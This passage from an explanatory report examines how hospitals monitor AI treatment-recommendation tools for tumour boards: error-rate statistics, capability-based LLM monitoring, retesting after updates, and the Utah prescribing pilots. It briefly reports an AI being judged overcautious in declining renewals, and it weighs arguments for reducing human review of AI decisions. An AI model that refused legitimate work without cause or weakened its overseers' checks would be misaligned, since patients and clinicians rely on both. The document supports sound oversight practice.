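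| Share of sound recommendations it overrides | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Total overrides | 115 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations it follows | 30 | 12 | 60 |

The override rate is the same in both versions of the second year, but the less careful board follows five times as many wrong recommendations. A committee that checked only the overrides could rate that board higher, because reviewers would judge 53% of its overrides to be right, compared with 37% of the careful board's.

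To find out whether the AI has improved or the board has stopped checking, the hospital has to review a random sample of the recommendations the board accepted. In a sample of 100, reviewers would expect to find about one wrong recommendation if the AI had improved, and six or seven if the board had stopped checking. They would learn very little from a sample of 20, because they would expect to find none or one in either case.

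The reviewers should be specialists who did not attend the meeting. They should not be told whether the recommendation came from the AI or the board, or what happened to the patient afterwards, since a bad outcome can make a reasonable plan look careless. They also need the original records, including any from other hospitals, because reviewers who saw only the AI's summary of Mrs Hall's case would approve the capecitabine.

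Such reviews take a lot of specialist time. Two specialists who each spend 15 minutes per case on 100 cases use 50 hours in total. They may also often disagree, as the graders in the Croatian lung cancer study did. A hospital should therefore ask them a narrower question than how good the plan was, such as whether it was unsafe given what the records showed that day, and have a third specialist settle disagreements.

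### How much can one board learn from its own cases?

Suppose reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen cases and find no serious error. The AI's true error rate could still be about 3%. If the rate is p, and errors occur independently, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%

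If reviewers find no errors in a reasonably large sample of n cases, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This bound is the highest error rate that remains plausible, and the true rate may be much lower. If the reviewers had found one serious error in the 100 cases, the bound would be about 4.7%.

Cases accumulate slowly for a tool with a narrow intended use. Mrs Hall's hospital might have two patients a week who need a decision about chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer, or about 100 a year.

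| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Upper 95% bound on the error rate | Time needed at 100 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 3 months |
| 100 | 3% | 1 year |
| 300 | 1% | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 years |

These bounds also assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 70% of them, the true rate could be as high as about 4.2% even when they find none in 100 cases. The uncertainty is much greater for smaller groups of patients. If 15 of the 100 patients were over 80 and the reviewers found no errors among them, the error rate for that age group could still be as high as 18%.

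Rare harms are the hardest to detect. If the AI made a fatal recommendation once in every 1,000 cases, a hospital with 100 cases a year would have about a 90% chance of seeing none in its first year. It would need roughly 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Thirty similar hospitals could collect that many in a year, which is the main reason to pool their data.

Radiologists have already started monitoring AI through an American College of Radiology registry, which automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals. According to Joyce and colleagues, the registry reports back to each hospital and can spot broader trends sooner than any one hospital could. To do the same, tumour boards would first have to agree on what counts as a serious error. They would also need to record each tool's version and data connections, because hospitals that use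 the same product in different ways are not really testing the same thing.

Pooling results can also hide a fault at one hospital. If the tool made no serious errors at 29 hospitals but made them in 5% of cases at the thirtieth, the combined rate would be less than 0.2%. A registry should therefore send each hospital its own result alongside the total. Hospitals may hesitate to share their mistakes for fear of being sued, and Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider legal protection for hospitals that share them.

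### Capability-based monitoring

A conventional risk model is trained for one task on data from a particular population. Its accuracy usually declines as patients and treatments change, so hospitals monitor each model for that decline. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that this approach suits LLMs badly. A general-purpose LLM isn't trained for one clinical task in one population, so a hospital can't assume that its accuracy will decline in the same way. The same LLM may also have dozens of uses in a hospital, far too many to monitor separately.

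Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring the abilities that different AI tasks share. They list eight families of capability: summarising, extracting information, classifying, supporting decisions, simplifying, translating, retrieving documents and acting as a safety check on other models. They published the peer-reviewed version in May 2026.

Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that uses an LLM to summarise hospital stays, write consultation notes and draft discharge instructions. Staff report information missing from each type of document, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the LLM omits facts once the input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the input solves the problem for all three tasks.

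Combining error counts from an LLM's different uses can reveal a problem that is unclear from one use alone. Suppose an LLM normally omits an important fact from 1% of the documents it writes, and reviewers find 3 omissions in 100 tumour board summaries. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 8% of the time, so the committee might reasonably wait. If reviewers also find 3 in 100 discharge summaries and 3 in 100 consultation notes, the total is 9 in 300. Chance would produce at least 9 only about 0.4% of the time, which is a strong reason to investigate.

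Combining results across tasks has no advantage if the tasks do not share the fault. Mrs Hall's summary was wrong because a data connection was missing. The LLM could summarise perfectly everywhere else, and combining the results would make the tumour board's problem harder to see. Kellogg and colleagues warn hospitals to confirm that a failure comes from the LLM and not from the software around it. They also acknowledge that very high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations that no human reviews, will still need their own monitoring. An LLM that proposes chemotherapy to a busy board arguably belongs in the same group, even though a clinician makes the decision.

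One proposal for keeping the work manageable is to have automated measures and a second LLM screen large numbers of outputs, with humans reviewing the ones they flag. The second LLM also needs regular checks against human judgement, and it can't detect a result that is missing from the records both LLMs receive.

This kind of monitoring also depends on knowing where staff use LLMs. Kellogg and colleagues expect some people to develop private uses and not report them. A board member who pastes a case into a personal chatbot before a meeting could bring an AI's opinion into the discussion without it appearing in the hospital's figures. Kellogg and colleagues would encourage staff to declare such uses by offering recognition and help connecting those uses to the hospital's systems, which seems more likely to work than a ban alone.

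### What needs retesting after an update?

An update can correct one mistake and introduce another. In the example by Dennstädt and colleagues, the hospital installs a new version only after obtaining the developer's revised technical file and reviewing the new test results. It also tests new versions on past cases. Before first using the tool, the hospital had tested it on 100 of its own past cases, with extra checks for patients over 80.

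One hundred ordinary cases are too few to rule out a serious error rate of 3%. A hospital can learn more from 100 difficult ones: past errors and near misses, relapsed patients, missing or outdated results, and cases in which the right answer is to order another test. The collection should include Mrs Hall's case twice, once with only her old kidney result and once with the new one added. Kellogg and colleagues also recommend keeping example inputs for every task, so that staff can confirm a fault and check that a correction works.

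Running the old and new versions of the AI on the same cases reduces reviewers' work. If the recommendations differ for 8 of 100 patients, reviewers can start with those 8. They should still sample the other 92, since both versions may make the same mistake. They should also run each case several times, because an LLM's answer can vary between runs.

How much to retest depends on what has changed. The table is a synthesis and not a published standard.

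| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The LLM itself | Everything it does: summaries, staging, recommendations, and whether it asks for missing facts |
| The instructions given to the LLM | Every task that uses those instructions |
| The guideline edition | Patients whose treatment should now change, and some whose treatment should not |
| A connection to hospital data | Dates, units, missing results and patient identity |
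| The screen layout | Whether clinicians still notice dates and warnings |

Developers do not always announce that they have modified a model, so the hospital may not know. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a clear channel for developers to tell hospitals about updates that may need an unplanned check. A hospital can also look for changes itself by running the same 20 test cases every week and comparing the answers. Kellogg and colleagues add that a sudden change in the length or speed of responses can be a sign that the model was modified.

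Updates also weaken the evidence the hospital has already collected. A year without serious errors on version 4.2 is much weaker evidence about version 5, which may use a different LLM. If the developer replaced the model every three months, Mrs Hall's hospital would see only about 25 relevant patients per version, and could never rule out a serious error rate of 11% from its own cases. It could pool its cases with other hospitals that use the same version, or ask the developer for fewer updates and wait longer for improvements.

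### What have hospitals reported?

No hospital appears to have published monitoring results for a tumour board AI in routine use. Duke Health uses dashboards to count AI-related problems by severity, tool and location, but Joyce and colleagues do not give the counts. They also describe Bryan Health, another US hospital system, which had a detailed process for assessing AI tools before use but was still working out how to monitor them afterwards. Dennstädt and colleagues describe an invented hospital whose quarterly report includes three near misses that human reviewers caught.

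Evidence from other parts of medicine supports local checks. Kellogg and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Wong and colleagues tested a commercial sepsis model already used by hundreds of US hospitals. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed substantially worse than its developer had reported. Wong and colleagues could compare the model's alerts with which patients later had sepsis, but a tumour board cannot check the plans it rejects against outcomes in this way.

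## Could AI settle some cases without the board?

After a few years of monitoring, a hospital might find that its board almost never changes the AI's plan for one kind of patient. Someone would then ask why 15 specialists still discuss such patients every week.

The first argument for no longer discussing every patient is workload. In the survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 46% of respondents attended more than one kind of cancer board, and the College estimates that people who attend three spend 6 to 12 hours a week on meetings and preparation. One respondent warned that having two to four minutes to prepare and present a patient can lead to "errors of omission". Another suggested that about 80% of cases could follow standard pathways. If so, a board with two hours for 40 patients could spend 15 minutes on each of the 8 who needed discussion, instead of 3 minutes on each of the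 40. The 80% is one person's estimate, but respondents asked for better selection of cases in 410 comments.

Discussion also causes delay. A patient with a routine cancer who misses this week's list may wait another week for a recommendation that every board member could have predicted.

A bolder claim is that human review can make decisions worse. Review fixes some of the AI's mistakes and spoils some of its sound plans, so it does more good than harm only if the AI is wrong often enough. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a board catches 70% of wrong recommendations and overrides 5% of sound ones. If e is the AI's error rate, the two effects balance when:

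0.7e = 0.05(1 − e), so e = 0.05 / 0.75 = 6.7%

If the AI were wrong less often than that, the board would spoil more plans than it fixed. This assumes that every mistaken override leaves the patient worse off. If only one in five did, the break-even error rate would fall to 1.4%. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious.

### Does AI do better without the clinician?

Several experiments, including the three already described, have found that AI alone scored higher than clinicians who used it. In another, McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 clinicians difficult published cases and an experimental Google LLM based on PaLM 2, a 2023 model, and counted how often the right diagnosis appeared in a list of ten.

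| Study | Model | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues | LLM based on PaLM 2 | 36% | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout with search | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they combined 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together helped when the people were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better.

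The experiments in the table used written cases or exam questions, and most tested diagnosis, so they don't show that AI would do better than a tumour board on real records. The Ukrainian study included an AI-only group of cancer patients, but it is unclear whether a clinician reviewed their plans.

Nobody appears to have compared a tumour board that uses 2026 models with those models alone. The nearest evidence comes from *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI alone on 72 real cases from a clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Some systems used a single model without search, some could search the web or the medical literature, and some divided the task among several agents.

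Each plan earned points for sound advice and lost points for unsafe or unsupported advice, according to about 15 criteria written for that patient. The best setup averaged 0.594 out of a possible 1. It used Claude Opus 4.8, which could create its own specialist agents and passed the draft to a fact checker. Search tools and extra agents helped some models and made others worse.

The 59% score measures how well the plans met a set of criteria, not how many of the plans were right. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models under test, wrote the criteria after seeing what the patients' oncologists had decided, so a defensible plan that differed from theirs could lose points. Nobody has yet checked these criteria against ones written by doctors. Across all the models, scores were lowest for stage III disease (0.441) and highest for stage I (0.545), but with only 18 patients at each stage, chance could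 explain the gap.

An oncologist's review of ten of the plans is more worrying, because it found 75 errors, including 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations and 12 missing ones. All ten plans came from Gemini 3.5 Flash in one of the best-scoring setups. Checking every claim took about 95 minutes per case. Plans with this many mistakes are not ready to take effect unchecked. Supporters of autonomy could fairly reply that a board with three minutes can't check them either, but that is a reason to ask the AI for something shorter and easier to verify.

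### Medical AI that already acts alone

The longest-established example is an eye test for people with diabetes, a condition that can damage the retina before they notice any loss of sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, for use in ordinary clinics. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether they show more than mild disease. If they do, it refers the patient to an eye specialist, and if not, it recommends another test in 12 months. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

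Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse 819. Among them, it detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. It missed about one case in eight, which the next annual test could find. The developer, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as instructed.

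In Britain, some NHS hospitals use DERM, an AI system made by Skin Analytics, to assess moles and other marks that a GP has referred urgently as possible skin cancer. Staff photograph the mark through a magnifying lens. If DERM classes it as harmless, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at the image. A dermatologist assesses all other marks. Where a dermatologist also checks the marks classed as harmless before discharge, DERM's role is advisory.

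In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE estimated that the software could roughly halve the number of these referrals dermatologists have to assess, but wanted better evidence on people with black or brown skin. Liability is less clear than for the eye test. If DERM missed a melanoma, the patient would probably sue the hospital, which could then try to recover money from the company.

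### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic has so far been advisory in practice. The AI can propose renewing a prescription that a clinician has already written, but as of October 2026 a physician had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot is still often described as autonomous, for example in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary on the state's decision not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company.

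The AI verifies the patient's identity and earlier prescription, then asks about side effects and changes in health. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, that physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the AI's recommended renewals. Physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

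Doctronic's agreement rate is 91% if only the first physician counts and 97% if either physician's approval is enough. The difference matters because Utah requires at least 95% agreement before another company's AI can prescribe with less supervision, although Doctronic has its own benchmarks. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The State of Utah notes that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and it has begun an independent evaluation.

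The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. In April the state's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension. The state refused, and the main reason it gave in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) was that a physician reviewed every decision. That reason supports the pilot's first phase but does not justify ending physician review.

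Accounts of the next phase differ. Healthesystems describes a physician reviewing every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the AI has sent it, whereas Fierce Healthcare describes checks on 10% of cases. Utah now requires the AI to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before moving on, where it used to require 250 in total.

A second company, Nolla Health, may reach autonomy sooner. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the company's app began prescribing for acne on 5 October. The app analyses photographs of the patient's face and can choose from eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, physicians review prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400, the AI will send prescriptions itself and a physician will review them weekly. After that, a physician will check at least 10% each month.

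Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor exercises, that also start with clinicians reviewing the AI's decisions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

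Utah has not excused anyone from liability to patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring its system and leaves patients free to sue. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must have insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims themselves. Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician, even when no physician has looked at it, so that physician could become a liability sink.

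### Does cancer treatment meet the same conditions?

These systems answer a narrow question, experts can check most of their answers, and patients can safely be referred to a clinician when the result is uncertain. A missed melanoma can kill, but a dermatologist can look at the same photograph, and a biopsy can usually show whether the mark is cancer.

| Condition | Eye test | Acne prescriptions | Mrs Hall's chemotherapy |
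|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | Is there more than mild disease? | Which of eight creams or gels, if any? | Which drugs, at what dose and for how long, or none? |
| Checkable answer | Specialists can grade the same photographs | Patient and doctor can see whether the skin improves | Nobody can know how she would have fared on another plan |
| Safe referral | Eye specialist | Physician by video | The board, if the AI recognises that she needs it |
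| Likely result of a mistake | Delay until the next test, or an unnecessary referral | Redness, dryness or peeling | Severe side effects, or a relapse that treatment could have prevented |

Even with healthy kidneys, Mrs Hall would have several reasonable options, and the choice would depend partly on her preferences. Adding oxaliplatin might lower her risk of relapse, but it can leave the fingers numb for years. If she plays the piano every day, she may decide that the benefit isn't worth it. An AI could ask her about this, but it would have to help her weigh the lower risk of relapse against the risk of numbness, not just record her answer.

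The results also arrive late. Suppose 30% of patients relapse within three years after a board chooses their chemotherapy, and a hospital wants to know whether an AI acting alone would raise that rate to 33%. A randomised trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time the last patient had been followed for three years, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

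Missing data is the hardest problem, because an AI refers a case only if something triggers the referral. Almeida and colleagues cite research in which models' performance barely changed after researchers removed key information from the question. If an AI chose Mrs Hall's drug from her old kidney result, nothing would trigger a referral.

Unlike most tumour board tools, Doctronic's system asks the patient whether anything has changed. Mrs Hall would have mentioned her hospital stay if asked. An AI could ask every patient this before chemotherapy and automatically request a new kidney test if the last one was too old. This would be a better first use of autonomy than choosing the drug, because the decision is narrow, anyone can check the date of the last test, and a mistake usually means one extra blood test.

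### Protocols in place of a full discussion

British boards can already settle straightforward cases without AI or a full discussion. Under NHS England's 2020 guidance, a board agrees in advance on standard treatment protocols for common situations. Before each meeting, one or more experienced members sort the patients. Those who fit a protocol receive the agreed recommendation but stay on the list, so any member can ask for a discussion. The treating clinician still sees the patient and orders the treatment.

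Many hospitals have struggled to make this work. In the Royal College of Radiologists' survey, 51% of respondents who knew of the guidance said their boards followed it only to some extent. Some described resistance to change, and the College also blames defensive medicine, in which doctors refer patients for discussion partly to protect themselves. One respondent reported fewer repeat discussions and more time for complex patients, but thought the approach failed in teams whose members didn't trust each other. AI would not solve that problem, because a surgeon who won't accept a colleague's judgement that a case is routine is unlikely to accept a computer's.

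AI could still make the sorting quicker and more thorough, and 84 comments in the survey suggested using technology this way for routine cases. An LLM could read every letter in a patient's file, look for facts that rule out the protocol, and sort the patient again if a new result arrived after the meeting. A busy doctor is unlikely to do all that for 40 patients. Fixed rules could handle structured data, such as age and kidney function, and would be easier to test than an LLM.

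A sorting error is much more serious when the AI sends a complex case to a protocol than when it sends a straightforward case to the board, which loses only three minutes. The patient with the complex case misses the only meeting at which several specialists would have considered her case together. Someone with rectal cancer might go straight to surgery, which cannot be undone, when she should have had radiotherapy first.

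Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients are straightforward and 300 are complex. The AI sends 95% of the straightforward patients to a protocol, and 2% of the complex ones by mistake:

| | Sent to a protocol | Sent to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward (700) | 665 | 35 |
| Complex (300) | 6 | 294 |

At three minutes per case, the board saves about 34 hours of meetings, or roughly 500 hours of staff time if 15 people attend, but six complex patients miss a discussion. This could be worthwhile if the board spends the saved time on the other 294 complex patients and the treating clinicians recognise most of the six as complex, but not if the hospital simply shortens the meetings.

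An AI would probably classify Mrs Hall's case as straightforward, because her cancer is common, her operation was complete and the kidney result on file is normal. But the board had the same outdated result, so three minutes of discussion might not have helped her either. A protocol that required a recent kidney test and a question about hospital stays could protect her better than the meeting would. She would be in real danger only if the hospital removed both the board and the oncologist's check.

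### What evidence would justify each step?

Utah reduces human review of AI in stages, and a company that misses a benchmark cannot move to the next stage. For acne prescriptions, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", facts such as pregnancy that should block the prescription. A severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

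The design is sensible, but a record of no missed hard stops can be weak evidence when few patients had a reason to block the prescription, even if the total number of patients is large. If only 10 of the first 100 patients had such a reason and the AI caught all 10, it could still be missing as many as 26% of these cases.

A tumour board could move in similar stages. No regulator has set the steps below, which combine Utah's approach with the problems described above.

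| Step | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| The AI advises on every case | Tests on the hospital's own past cases, including some with missing or outdated results |
| The AI sorts cases and a clinician confirms each one | Comparison with specialists who sorted the same cases without seeing the AI's answer |
| The AI sorts cases and clinicians check a sample | At least 300 complex cases with none sent to a protocol, so that the true rate is probably below 1% |
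| The AI orders treatment under one protocol | A large randomised trial that measures serious harm and relapse, automatic checks for recent results, and a developer that accepts liability |

A hospital might reach the third step within a few years for a common cancer, but the fourth would take much longer.

### Must a person answer for the decision?

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says AI practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as humans, and he doubts that it can, HealthDay reports. Good enough trials could settle that doubt. But even if the AI chose chemotherapy better than any board, one could still object that a person should be accountable for a decision that can kill.

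On this view, a patient who is harmed is owed an explanation as well as compensation. The explanation should come from someone who considered her case and was free to choose differently. A company can pay damages and publish a log, but nobody there considered Mrs Hall's case. Doctors also have a personal reason to take care, because they can lose their licence.

However, if human review left five more patients in every 1,000 with worse treatment, insisting on it would harm those five to reassure everyone else. Many patients already accept an eye test that no doctor reads, and some might prefer the more accurate treatment plan if offered the choice.

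The objection is more persuasive for chemotherapy than for a retinal photograph, because the right treatment depends partly on what the patient is willing to endure. But it is a stronger argument for keeping the treating clinician than for a full board discussion. Most board members never meet Mrs Hall, while her oncologist can listen to her, change the plan and explain it afterwards. A doctor's name on the prescription is not enough to meet the objection. In Utah's later phases, the named physician could answer for the protocol but not for applying it to a patient whose file they had never opened.
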